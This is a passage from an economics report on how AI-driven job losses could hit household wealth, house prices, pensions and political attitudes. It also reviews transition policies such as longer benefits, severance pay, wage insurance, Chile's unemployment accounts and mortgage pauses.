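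According to Fortune, a big fall in asset prices does far more harm at 67 than at 32, because the older person has less time to recover. A layoff can also leave a 47-year-old with little time to recover, since she may have to sell assets within months.

Retirement funds may soon hold shares in even more AI companies. Baron (2026), in *AI Giants May Soon Enter Your Retirement Portfolio. Should You Worry?*, explains that if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, many Americans will own stakes in them without choosing to. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Bill Megginson, a finance professor at the University of Oklahoma, told DW that many managers of large funds also worry about high prices but are "staying the course, queasily."

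### Homes near AI money and homes near AI layoffs

AI could raise house prices in one district and lower them in another a few miles away, whatever it does to national interest rates. Suppose the return that buyers demand rises from 5 to 6 percent everywhere. In an expensive district close to AI companies, employees who have sold shares compete for a fixed number of houses, and expected annual rent growth rises from 1 to 3 percent. A house there that would rent for $60,000 a year rises from $1.5 million to $2 million. In a cheaper suburb where rent growth stays at 1 percent, a $500,000 house falls to $400,000.

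The San Francisco Bay Area is a likely place for this kind of split. Many of the people who own shares in AI companies live there, as do many software and office workers whose jobs AI could change, and steep land and water limit building. A fall in AI shares could narrow the split by removing the wealthiest buyers.

The China shock is only a rough guide to which homes would lose value. In American factory areas, the cheapest third of homes gained the least value, probably because factory workers lived in them. The jobs most exposed to AI pay better, so layoffs of analysts and programmers would hurt the prices of mid-priced and fairly expensive homes more, while clerical layoffs would affect cheaper ones. And if AI makes a city richer, as robots seem to have done in China, home prices could rise even as some residents lose work.

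There is little evidence on AI and local house prices, so these are inferences from the formula and from earlier shocks. The only fairly safe conclusion is that a national house price index will be a poor guide to the value of a displaced worker's home.

### The 2026 warnings about white-collar mortgages

In February 2026, James van Geelen's firm, Citrini Research, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay describing an imagined economy two years later. In its scenario, AI destroys coding jobs first and then most other office work. Productivity and unemployment both rise, income tax revenue collapses and people stop paying their mortgages. The essay drew 16 million views on X, according to RBC Wealth Management's *What History Says About AI and Your Portfolio* (2026), and IBM's shares fell 13 percent in one day.

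The fall in IBM's share price is evidence that investors are nervous, but it is not evidence about mortgages. A company's share price falls 13 percent if the gap between the discount rate and expected long-run growth widens from 4 to 4.6 percentage points, so a modest drop in expected growth is enough to cause a fall that size.

Economists have been skeptical of the essay. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview with one of the economists who developed the interest-rate argument, calls it "famous but flawed". Halperin also discusses why the growth that Silicon Valley expects has not shown up in interest rates. If bond investors expected anything as dramatic as the essay describes, bond prices should reflect it, although the models above differ on whether prices would rise or fall.

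The mechanism the essay describes is partly sound. Lenders check a borrower's income when they make the loan. A financial analyst who takes home $8,000 a month and pays $2,800 on her mortgage spends 35 percent of her take-home pay on it. If her next job pays 30 percent less, the share rises to 50 percent. Her good credit score would still reflect payments she made on her old salary.

But an owner with enough equity can sell instead of defaulting, and the median American homeowner has $230,000 in equity. For a wave of defaults, professionals would have to lose work quickly enough that many sold at once, and house prices would have to fall sharply in the places where they lost it. Recent buyers with small down payments are the most vulnerable, since a fall of 10 or 15 percent could wipe out their equity. The essay also assumes that the owners of AI companies spend little of their gains and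 that governments do little in response. Each step is possible, but the essay gives no evidence of how likely they are to happen together.

### Pensions that depend on both shares and interest rates

A defined-benefit pension promises a set income, but a fall in both share prices and interest rates can leave the plan short of money, as happened at Bethlehem Steel. AI could raise or lower both.

The pension plan described earlier must pay $1,000 a year for 20 years and needs $13,590 at 4 percent interest. Suppose it has exactly that amount, with 60 percent in shares and the rest in bonds that pay out on the same schedule as the pensions. If AI lifts shares by 30 percent and raises interest rates to 5 percent, the plan has 125 percent of what it needs. If shares fall by 30 percent and interest rates drop to 3 percent, it has 78 percent.

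Government workers depend on plans like this more than most workers do, and federal pension insurance doesn't cover them. Equable, a nonprofit that studies public pensions, argues that these funds depend on high AI share prices more than most trustees and members realize. A state can raise taxes or contributions to cover a shortfall, which private employers in trouble can't do. But if AI also cut income tax revenue, as in the Citrini essay's scenario, the state would have less money to cover it.

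AI could help people whose pensions are fixed in dollars by slowing inflation. Kung, Paron and their co-author note that the inflation rate implied by bond prices also fell around AI model releases. If inflation were 2 percent instead of 3, the worker in the earlier example who lost her job at 50 would have a yearly pension at 65 with about $16,700 of buying power instead of $14,400.

### Whether exposed workers can hedge with AI shares

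A hedge is an asset that gains value when something else you depend on loses value. If an office worker owns shares in AI companies that profit by replacing office workers, the gains on her shares should offset her lost pay.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models a sudden leap in AI that raises the economy's total spending by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household spends 25 percent less than before. In the model, AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent. Their dividends grow to 3.2 times their earlier level, while other companies' dividends grow to 1.2 times theirs.

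The invented family from the opening section spends $54,000 a year, so a 25 percent cut would be $13,500 a year. By a rough calculation, if share prices follow dividends, $10,000 in AI shares would grow to $32,000 and cover the cut for 28 months. The same money in other shares would grow to $12,000 and cover about 11 months. At a 4 percent return, the family would have needed about $34,000 in AI shares before the leap to cover the whole cut for ten years, or about $105,000 to cover it permanently.

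Hedging with AI shares is also expensive. In Chen's model, when investors put the chance of such a leap at 1 percent a year, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, because so many people want the protection. If the leap never comes, buyers have paid about double for the same income. The protection is also only partial, because founders and early investors own much of the AI industry privately. It would improve if more AI companies listed their shares on the stock market.

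AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity* from Chen's outline, and Chen points out in the preface that one of its propositions, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The hedging result doesn't depend on that proposition. But the model leaves out ordinary slumps, when the hedge would do the most harm.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, used résumés and job postings to count employees with AI skills at American listed companies between 2010 and 2018. Shares in firms that hired more of these workers came to move more with the whole stock market. The usual measure of this is beta, the percentage by which a share tends to move when the market moves 1 percent. Beta rose by 0.05 for firms one standard deviation above average in AI hiring.

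That is a small change, since a beta 0.05 higher would make the loss one percentage point larger if the market fell 20 percent. The effect was also larger on days when the market did well, when beta rose by 0.08, than on other days, when it rose by 0.04. But Babina and colleagues found that the shares' total volatility stayed about the same, because the movements specific to each company shrank as the market-wide ones grew. An index fund already removes most company-specific risk, so the change leaves someone who holds one slightly worse off. The data end before ChatGPT's release, and in that period firms mostly used AI to develop products.

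Choosing the right shares is hard because their link with AI use varies by industry. Borri and colleagues found the most positive link among retailers and the most negative among health companies and makers of everyday goods. They also found that people whose jobs involve a lot of analysis tended to work in industries whose shares did worse as AI use grew, while people whose jobs involve persuading or instructing others tended to work in industries whose shares did better. The link with occupations is weak, but it suggests that analysts should be wary of their own employers' shares.

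Many people own shares that could lose value at the same time as their income falls. Massa and Simonov (2006), in *Hedging, Familiarity and Portfolio Choice*, found that Swedish investors tended to buy shares closely related to the source of their income, because those shares were familiar. A programmer with a salary from a software company, stock options in it and a technology fund could lose income and savings in the same downturn.

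Economic theory also gives workers with uncertain jobs a reason to own fewer shares of any kind. In the model in *Labor Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, young people take little risk with their savings because they face frequent job changes and unknown careers. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, a 2026 Cambridge working paper, extends this research to AI. The reason to own fewer shares conflicts with the reason to own AI shares as insurance against job loss. An AI fund gains value if the worker's job disappears because AI succeeds, but it loses value if she loses the job in a crash.

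Most exposed workers have too little saved for AI shares to protect them against losing their jobs. The clerk with $7,000 would need that money within days of a layoff, and no plausible gain on it would make up for the lost career earnings. A modest holding of AI shares, inside a broad fund, makes sense for someone like the analyst with $70,000, as long as she first sets aside enough cash to cover her monthly shortfall for six months to a year.

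### Three price paths for one family

The invented family has $6,000 in the bank, $60,000 in a retirement account and a $300,000 home with a $180,000 mortgage. The table shows how long the family's money would last on three invented paths if one earner were laid off, assuming the whole retirement account is in shares.

- Shares rise 30 percent and local homes fall 20 percent, because AI makes companies more profitable while a big local employer cuts its office staff.
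- Shares rise 30 percent and homes rise 15 percent, because the gains spread through the local economy.
- Shares fall 35 percent, homes fall 15 percent and the other earner loses hours, so that the monthly gap grows to $2,500.

| | Today's prices | Shares up, homes down | Both up | Shares and jobs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly gap | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Retirement account after tax and penalty | $46,800 | $60,800 | $60,800 | $30,400 |
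| Cash from selling the home | $102,000 | $45,600 | $144,300 | $59,700 |
| Months covered without selling the home | 35 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| Months covered after selling everything | 103 | 75 | 141 | 38 |

The family owns a $300,000 house and a $60,000 account, so its wealth depends far more on house prices in its town than on the stock market. When shares rise and the price of the house falls 20 percent, the account gains $14,000, but the cash the family could get from the home drops by $56,400. Shares would have to more than double to make up for that loss.

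If both rise, the family is much richer but can't pay its bills for any longer than on the first path, unless it sells the house or arranged to borrow against it before the layoff. A renting family gains nothing from higher house prices and may lose if rents rise too. If its $1,500 rent goes up by 15 percent, its monthly gap widens to $1,725, and $6,000 in the bank lasts about three and a half months instead of four.

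The third path is the dangerous one. Falling prices alone would cut the time a household could cover without selling its home from 35 months to 24, and losing the other earner's pay would cut it to 15. Analysts at the investment firm PIMCO say this could start when shares in companies disrupted by AI fall and their managers lose confidence and lay people off. PIMCO estimates that if AI displaced 2 percent of the workers in highly exposed occupations, the United States could have nearly a million fewer jobs and unemployment could rise by half a percentage point.

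The family could move half of the retirement account into cash in advance. On the third path, that would add about three months to the 15. On the first two, it would take about five months off the 45. A family that would struggle after 15 months should probably accept that trade, even if it thinks a crash is less likely than a boom.

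## Wealth, job loss and political attitudes

Families that lose work, or whose homes fall behind in value, may also change how they vote and what they want from the government. Researchers usually measure political stability by votes for populist or extreme parties, trust in government, demand for redistribution, and protest. Populist parties claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite. A rise in their vote suggests that people have lost patience with the established parties, but it doesn't mean that a country is breaking down, because voting for a populist party is a normal use of democracy. Most of the evidence comes from votes and survey answers, and very little covers protest.

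### Import competition and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, used the same kind of regional comparison as the research on jobs to study American elections in places with more and less exposure to Chinese imports. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in a place at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed place |
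|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
| Turnout in elections to Congress, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Campaign donations from left-wing donors, 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Campaign donations from right-wing donors, 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |

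Donations from moderate donors did not clearly rise. Exposure to imports had no clear effect on how much cable news people watched, but it moved viewers toward Fox, which leans right.

The Republican Party won more seats without winning a larger share of the congressional vote. It seems to have gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained votes in districts that were already safe for one party. The estimates for each type of district are imprecise, but they would explain how a small shift in votes could change the winner in many districts.

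Import competition had little effect on which party won House seats until 2010, when most of the surge in imports was over, and the effect then lasted through 2016. A few elections with little change in results after a wave of AI layoffs would therefore be weak evidence that voters had accepted the layoffs.

The same economic shock also helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority and liberal Democrats in the other counties. In those other counties, the chance of electing a liberal Democrat rose by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, almost entirely because liberal Democrats replaced moderate ones. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a chance finding.

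The move away from the center has two proposed explanations. A shock raises claims for public benefits and lowers local tax revenue, so groups compete harder for public money. It may also change which group people feel they belong to. In a model by Gennaioli and Tabellini, voters who lose from globalization start to identify more with their nation or culture and less with their economic class. They then want more protection from imports and less redistribution. If the model is right, people who lose work to AI won't necessarily ask for higher taxes on those who profit from it.

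The estimates have wide margins of error. The 11.8-point rise in the chance of a Republican win could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 23 points, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". They also calculated that halving the growth in Chinese imports would have given Hillary Clinton the presidency in 2016 by tipping Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. But this assumes that imports affected the election only through local vote shares and not, for instance, through the choice of candidates.

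The regional comparison doesn't show whether voters with savings reacted differently from voters without them. House prices also grew more slowly in American factory areas, so some of the political effect may have come through the value of people's homes.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Automation can create winners and losers in the same town, which a comparison of regions would miss. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated each person's own exposure to robots, in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. The measure has three ingredients:

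exposure = sum over occupations of (chance that someone with this background would once have worked in it × how easily machines can do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country that year

The chances are based on the labor market before the robots arrived. Using people's current jobs would count a man who lost a factory job to a robot and now works in a shop as unexposed.

Suppose that, given their age, schooling and home region, someone would have had a 40 percent chance of being a machine operator and a 60 percent chance of being a driver. If machines can do 80 percent of an operator's work and 30 percent of a driver's, that person's score is 0.50, the average of the two shares weighted by the chance of holding each job. A neighbor whose background made teaching likely might score 0.10. Exposure grows for both as their country installs more robots.

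People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues accounted for the usual explanations for such votes: hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. In a working paper on the same question, they also found that more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Automation thus seems to lower political trust as well as change how people vote.

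In a Bocconi University article, Colantone gives one reason for optimism. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots tend to succeed, and the money they make could pay for redistribution and for rebuilding regional economies. AI should be similar. But politicians would have to win elections on a promise to collect and share that money, and the workers who would gain most may be voting for parties that care more about immigration.

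### House prices and populist votes in the Nordic countries

The best evidence that wealth affects populist voting comes from Denmark. Ansell, Hjorth and colleagues, in *Sheltering Populists*, followed about 1,400 voting precincts, each with around 3,000 eligible voters, through ten national and European elections between 1998 and 2015. They asked whether support for the Danish People's Party, a right-wing populist party, grew more slowly where house prices rose faster. In simplified form, they estimated

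change in the party's vote share = β × change in local house price + swing in that election + other local changes

Subtracting the swing in each election removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a scandal or a recession. β was −3 percentage points for each extra 10,000 kroner (about €1,350) per square meter, which is a million kroner of extra wealth on a 100-square-meter home. If the party gained 8 points in a typical precinct, it would be expected to gain only 5 in one where prices rose by 10,000 kroner more per square meter.

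Ansell and colleagues also compared the tenth of precincts where prices rose most with the tenth where they rose least. Adjusted for inflation, prices doubled in the first group and fell 15 percent in the second. Support for the party was similar in both groups at the first two elections, but by 2015 the gap was almost 10 percentage points.

They then tested other explanations. The estimate stayed at about −3 when they accounted for changes in unemployment, income, education, immigration and the mix of jobs. It was similar within the Copenhagen region, so a split between town and country doesn't explain it. It also held in areas where few people moved in or out, so it is probably not the result of populist voters moving to cheaper places. Price changes in one period did not predict changes in the party's support in earlier periods, as they might have if some slow decline were driving both.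 A hidden cause could still explain the result, but it would have to be about twenty times as strong as local income, the most powerful factor they measured.

Unemployment hardly differed between the most and least expensive tenths of Danish postal areas, and median income differed by only €6,000. Wealth differed far more. Someone who bought a median-priced home in central Copenhagen in 1998 had gained about €400,000 by 2015, after inflation. A buyer in Næstved, an hour's drive away, had gained €2,400.

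When house prices fall, homeowners may react to their lost wealth or to being unable to afford a move to a more prosperous place. Renters may also see falling prices as a sign that their community is declining. To distinguish these explanations, Ansell and colleagues used election surveys of 6,869 people. A price increase of 10,000 kroner per square meter lowered the chance of voting for the party by 3.3 percentage points among owners and 2.5 among renters. This difference could be due to chance, so the surveys can't separate the effect of people's own wealth from that of their area's fortunes. Danish rent control keeps higher house prices from raising most rents, so rising prices would probably please renters less in a country without it.

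The pattern was similar in Sweden, where each extra €1,000 per square meter was associated with a loss of 1 to 2 points for the Sweden Democrats. It was somewhat stronger but less certain in Finland, and weak in Norway. Norway's Progress Party had been in government since 2013, which may have made it less appealing to discontented voters.

The housing estimate hardly changes after controlling for local unemployment and jobs, so asset values seem to have a separate political effect. Ansell and colleagues did not test whether a job loss has a smaller political effect where homes have gained value.

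### Homeowners and the Brexit vote

In Britain's 2016 referendum, support for leaving the European Union was lower where house prices were higher. Adler and Ansell (2019), in *Housing and populism*, found that median local house prices alone accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the Leave vote between local authorities in England and Wales. The Leave vote was 19 percentage points lower in an area with a typical house price of £420,000, such as Mole Valley in Surrey, than in one with a typical price of £160,000, such as Medway in Kent. After they allowed for pay, unemployment, age, immigration and the share of factory jobs, the gap was about 14 points.

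The pattern also appeared within cities. In Bristol, the Leave vote was over 60 percent in Hartcliffe and Withywood, where homes are cheap, and under 25 percent in Clifton, where they are expensive. (Ward-level results exist only for authorities that chose to release them.)

Adler and Ansell used survey data to compare how homeowners and non-owners voted in the Brexit referendum. Where the typical home cost £100,000, owners had a 59 percent chance of voting Leave and non-owners 54 percent. Where it cost £750,000, the figures were 37 and 44 percent. Owners were therefore more likely than non-owners to vote for the status quo where homes were expensive, but slightly less likely where homes were cheap.

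In the second round of the 2017 French presidential election, people in a *département* where house prices had risen 20 percent since 2007 were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote for the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen than people where prices had stagnated. Homeowners and non-owners reacted more alike in France.

These comparisons cover a single election, so they are weaker than the Danish evidence. Expensive places also have more graduates, younger workers and better jobs, and controls can't capture every difference. A more recent preprint, *Revisiting housing and populism*, disputes part of the British result. It finds no evidence that owning a home in an expensive area affects support for Reform, Britain's main right-wing populist party. But it finds that social housing tenants are more likely to vote Reform and to oppose immigration in areas where many people have insecure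 housing. Its explanation is that social housing is scarce and tenants feel they are competing for it.

Both findings can be true of the same country. Low house prices may have angered owners in declining towns in 2016, while high rents and long waiting lists anger tenants in expensive areas now. If AI makes some cities richer and others poorer, populist parties could gain in both.

### Savings and support for unemployment insurance

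*Middle Class Without a Net* (Hariri, Jensen and Lassen, 2020) examines whether people could spend their wealth quickly, whereas most research on housing and politics looks at the total value of what people own. The study links a large Danish survey of political views to government and bank data on respondents' savings, debts and work histories.

The argument starts from the idea that people with enough cash can insure themselves against unemployment, so generous benefits are worth less to them. People without cash need the benefits, even if they earn a good salary and own a house. A dentist with a large mortgage and an empty savings account may therefore want the same unemployment insurance as a cleaner.

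About 40 percent of survey respondents had too little liquid wealth relative to their income to cushion a shock, close to estimates for the United States and other rich countries. Hariri and colleagues found that these people, including those with high total wealth, were more likely to support higher social insurance and more redistribution. The link held when they measured lack of liquid wealth by bank debt or by the interest rate people paid to borrow. It also appeared in a European survey covering 22 countries.

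This matches the Danish bank records, in which households with little liquid wealth cut their spending far more after a layoff than those with ample savings. People seem to know roughly how well they could cope, and they want public insurance to cover what they couldn't cover themselves.

The direction of causation is less certain. People might save little because the welfare state already protects them, or because they are impatient by nature. Hariri and colleagues checked people's savings from more than ten years before the survey. Both long-standing habits and recent setbacks helped explain who was short of cash, but habits seemed to matter more. Using up savings after a layoff might therefore change a person's views less than the gap in views between savers and non-savers suggests.

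### Experiments that gave people shares

Researchers can randomly assign people small amounts of stock, but not houses. A few weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters either to a control group or to an offer of $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian financial assets. Of the 1,036 people offered assets, 840 agreed to take part. For up to seven weeks, they had a reason to follow their asset's price and could buy or sell part of it each week. They answered questions about politics in surveys that appeared unrelated.

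In Israel, left and right differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. Parties on the left wanted to restart peace talks, while parties on the right were skeptical. Being offered assets lowered the chance of voting for the right by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36 percent in the control group, and raised the chance of voting for the left by 4 to 6 points, from 25 percent. The effect on voting intentions lasted at least a year. The $50 portfolios had almost as large an effect as the $100 ones.

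Jha and Shayo had some participants' holdings end before election day, and these people shifted toward voting for peace at least as much as the others. This suggests they were not voting to raise the price of their shares. Participants seem instead to have changed their view of the country's economy. They came to see a peace agreement as better for it than continued conflict, and they paid somewhat more attention to economic issues compared with security. These two changes account for about 30 percent of the rise in support for peace initiatives.

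The experiment shows that people who follow financial markets can start to think about political risk differently. It can't show the effect of having a financial cushion, because $100 would not cover anyone's bills for long. Participants who received the shares moved, if anything, slightly to the right in their views on redistribution and government intervention in markets.

In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo gave people from a national sample in England money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on policy questions and in their views on merit, personal responsibility and equality, apparently because they came to know markets better and distrust them less.

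### Whether ownership steadies politics or divides it

Many politicians and economists hope that owning a home or shares gives people something to lose from upheaval. The Israeli experiment supports this, as does evidence from Danish precincts where prices boomed. But ownership can also split a country into people who can look after themselves and people who need public help. The English experiment suggests this, as does earlier research by Ansell, which found that homeowners became less supportive of redistribution and social insurance as their homes gained value.

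Both effects can occur in the same person. A woman whose flat has doubled in price may see no reason to vote for a populist party or to pay more tax for unemployment benefits. Her wealth helps keep politics calm, but it also leaves a neighbor who rents and has lost his job with one fewer vote for the insurance he needs.

Assets also stop steadying their owners' political attitudes when they lose value. A home is the largest asset most families own, and its value depends on the local economy, which can do badly while the national economy does well. If a town's largest employer replaces its office staff with AI, homeowners there lose both jobs and housing wealth, while shareholders elsewhere gain. The British and Danish results suggest that these homeowners would be at least as angry as local renters.

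Shares in a broad fund would let people benefit from gains across the economy. But the richest tenth of American households own most shares, so a boom in AI shares gives most voters very little wealth to protect. Public wealth funds are one proposal for spreading ownership more widely.

The type of asset people own may also affect their support for social insurance. Rising home values seem to reduce support among owners, yet people with valuable homes and no cash still want it. A family whose wealth is all in its house might therefore vote against higher benefits while prices are rising, then find after a layoff that it can't spend that wealth.

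None of this research shows directly whether savings soften the political effect of losing a job. Autor's and Anelli's groups measured job shocks and political change, while Ansell's and Hariri's compared people or places by their wealth. A proper test would compare displaced workers with and without savings, and follow their votes and trust in government for several years. Denmark would be a good place for it, since Hariri and colleagues have already linked work histories, bank balances and political views for the same people there.

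Without such a test, the results together do not show that a displaced worker with six months of savings is less likely to turn to an extreme party than one with none. Such an effect is plausible, since savings spare families the worst cuts in spending. But the Danish voters in stagnating areas were reacting to falling behind others, which six months of savings would not have changed.

### Professionals who lose ground

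AI exposure is highest in well-paid office jobs, and people in these jobs have mostly gained from past technology. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* questions the usual view that educated people benefit from technological change. It links their party preferences to whether they feel threatened by technology, as part of a wider pattern in which technological change raises support for right-wing populist parties.

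A feeling of vulnerability can spread well before any layoffs. American workers already rate their risk of losing a job to AI far higher than layoff data suggest. If people vote according to these fears, the political reaction to AI may start while professionals still have their jobs and savings.

Fear does not always lead workers to demand policy changes, however. In three survey experiments run before ChatGPT came out and reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The information convinced them that automation was a threat, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Reading facts in a survey is a much weaker experience than watching colleagues lose their jobs, and AI is now far more familiar, so workers may react differently today. The Boston Fed survey shows that workers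 who fear AI expect to save less, but it doesn't show whether they also want higher benefits or tighter rules on AI.

Past shocks offer mixed clues about how professionals might react. The Danish areas that turned to populists had nearly the same incomes and unemployment as the booming ones, so people don't need to be poor to react to a loss of standing. But most of the voters who switched had previously supported mainstream right-wing parties, which not all professionals do. The American results also show that the same shock can strengthen the right in some communities and the left in others. So laid-off programmers in San Jose might turn against the established parties without supporting the parties that gained from the loss of factory jobs.

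Where workers who lose jobs to AI live could weaken or increase their political influence. Import competition changed who sat in Congress partly because job losses were concentrated in certain districts, some of them competitive. The clerical workers most vulnerable to AI hold a similar share of jobs in nearly every American city, so their discontent might shift the vote slightly nationwide but change few seats. Layoffs of highly paid staff would be more concentrated, in expensive cities where one party often wins by a wide margin.

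Professionals' views on public insurance may depend on how much cash they have. The financial analyst described earlier could live on her savings and benefits for more than a year, so by Hariri's argument she has little reason to want more insurance against a short spell of unemployment. A colleague on the same salary who spent her savings on a down payment has much more reason to want it, even though the two may have the same net worth.

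## What trials and past reforms suggest for transition policy

Governments have tried most of the policies now proposed for workers displaced by AI. Some replace lost income, some make it easier for families to use assets they already own, and some give families new assets. These policies differ in whom they reach, how fast the money arrives, whether it keeps its value when many people lose work at once, what they cost and how they change people's behavior.

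### Longer unemployment benefits

In a recession, Congress usually extends the standard 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. After 2008, people in the worst-hit states could draw benefits for up to 99 weeks. An extension postpones the 12 percent drop in spending that Ganong and Noel found when benefits run out. The money quickly reaches people already on benefits and doesn't depend on asset prices, but it doesn't help the majority of unemployed Americans, who receive no benefits.

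Extending unemployment benefits lengthens job searches, but not by much. Jesse Rothstein estimated that the extensions after 2008 raised the unemployment rate in early 2011, then about 9 percent, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up. The effect on later pay is also small. Nekoei and Weber found that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 percent, while Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender found that longer benefits in Germany lowered it slightly.

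AI layoffs might not trigger an extension of unemployment benefits. A standing US program adds weeks automatically when a state's unemployment rate is high and rising, and Congress tends to act when the national rate jumps. If AI displaced a fifth of the country's 2.5 million office clerks, the national rate would rise by only about 0.3 points, even though half a million people could run out of benefits.

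### Severance pay

Until 2003, Austrian law gave laid-off workers a lump sum of two months' pay if they had been with their employer for at least three years, and nothing otherwise. Card, Chetty and Weber compared workers on either side of this cutoff, using records of more than half a million job losses. Severance pay lowered the chance of finding a job in any given week by 8 to 12 percent. Extending unemployment benefits from 20 to 30 weeks lowered it by 5 to 9 percent over the first 20 weeks.

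Norway has a similar cutoff at age 50. According to *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (2012), a payment worth 1.2 months of median earnings lowered the share of people back in work after a year by seven percentage points. The effect was smaller for people with more wealth, which fits Chetty's liquidity effect.

Severance comes as soon as wages stop, but a bankrupt employer may not pay it. It also doesn't cover the self-employed, temporary staff or graduates who never got a first job. No US federal law requires employers to pay it.

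Austria's 2003 reform dealt with the bankruptcy risk. For new contracts, employers pay 1.53 percent of wages into an account outside the firm, which workers keep when they change jobs. After ten years the contributions add up to about 1.8 months of pay, compared with four months under the old law. The accounts are safer than the old severance pay and also cover people who resign, but long-serving workers get less when they are laid off.

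### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a worse-paid job part of the difference:

pay with wage insurance = new pay + ½ × (old pay − new pay)

A worker who used to earn $50,000 and takes a job at $40,000 gets $5,000 a year from the government. Someone still searching gets nothing, so the policy rewards going back to work.

The United States offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over under Trade Adjustment Assistance. It paid up to $10,000 in total over at most two years, and only if the new job paid $50,000 or less. Younger workers had to enroll in training to receive extended unemployment benefits.

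*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, using data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the study subtracts the difference between the same two age groups among workers whose firms had applied to the program and been turned down.

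Wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Nearly all of the earnings gain came from returning to work sooner.

Hyman and colleagues found no sign of lower wages in the new jobs, although economists had worried that a subsidy for lower pay would push people into bad jobs. Their explanation is that eligible workers accept lower offers but also search harder, so they find work before a long gap in their record makes the offers worse. Eligible workers changed industry no more often than others, despite hopes that the subsidy would move people into growing industries.

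The average recipient claimed about $5,600. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the government got back more than it spent, through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

That result comes from a very small program, for which fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing for unemployment benefits were eligible. In a program covering a large share of displaced workers, the people it helped might take jobs that others would have gotten. The people studied had also lost their jobs at around 50, and a subsidy might affect a 30-year-old's choices differently.

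Tight deadlines can keep people from using wage insurance. Before 2009, American workers had to find a new job within 26 weeks to qualify, and few received payments. Over 40 percent of eligible workers who later found jobs took longer than that. A Canadian trial with a 75 percent subsidy had the same deadline and only modest effects. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

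*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found in Virginia records that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance has the advantage of not requiring anyone to predict which occupations will still need people in five years.

The American limits would need to change to cover job losses from AI. The program closed to new applicants in 2022, and it covered only job losses linked to trade. The $50,000 limit would exclude the financial analyst described earlier, whose take-home pay after a 30 percent cut would be $67,200 a year. An office clerk over 50 whose salary fell from $42,000 to $29,400 would qualify for $525 a month and reach the $10,000 limit after 19 months.

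### Chile's unemployment accounts

Chile combines private savings with public insurance. Since 2002, employees with permanent contracts have paid 0.6 percent of their wages into a personal unemployment account. Their employers add 1.6 percent to it and pay another 0.8 percent into a common fund. Workers who lose their jobs draw on their own accounts first, and the common fund tops up the payments if their accounts hold too little.

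Five years of contributions come to about 1.3 months of pay before interest. At the current rates of 70 percent of old pay in the first month and 55 percent in the second, that lasts two months. The accounts are invested cautiously, so they keep their value in a slump. But a worker in a shrinking occupation who loses two jobs in three years would have little in the account the second time. About a quarter of Chilean workers are in informal jobs and mostly outside the system.

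Reyes, van Ours and Vodopivec found that people drawing on the common fund took jobs in a pattern that suggests some waited for their payments to run out. People drawing on their own savings accounts showed no such pattern, and among people without access to the common fund, those with larger balances did not return to work more slowly. Spending their own money seems to preserve people's incentive to find a job. But people with low pay and frequent layoffs have the smallest balances, so they depend on the common fund.

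### Pausing the mortgage

In March 2020 Congress let anyone with a federally backed mortgage, about 70 percent of borrowers, pause payments for up to a year, and regulators later extended the limit to 18 months for many. Borrowers only had to tell the lender that the pandemic had caused them hardship. Most lenders moved the missed payments to the end of the loan.

In effect, this let people borrow against their homes without the income check that stops the unemployed from doing so. The invented family with the $1,500 monthly gap pays $1,138 a month on its mortgage. A one-year pause would cut the gap to $362, and the $6,000 in the bank would last about 13 months instead of four. The family would owe another $13,656, due when it sold the house or finished paying the mortgage.

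Cherry, Jiang and colleagues followed American borrowers through May 2021 and included pauses on student, car and other loans. More than 70 million people had a loan paused, and together they skipped $86 billion of payments. Relief went mostly to vulnerable borrowers in hard-hit areas. About a third of those with a pause kept paying anyway, so they seem to have treated the pause as a credit line for emergencies.

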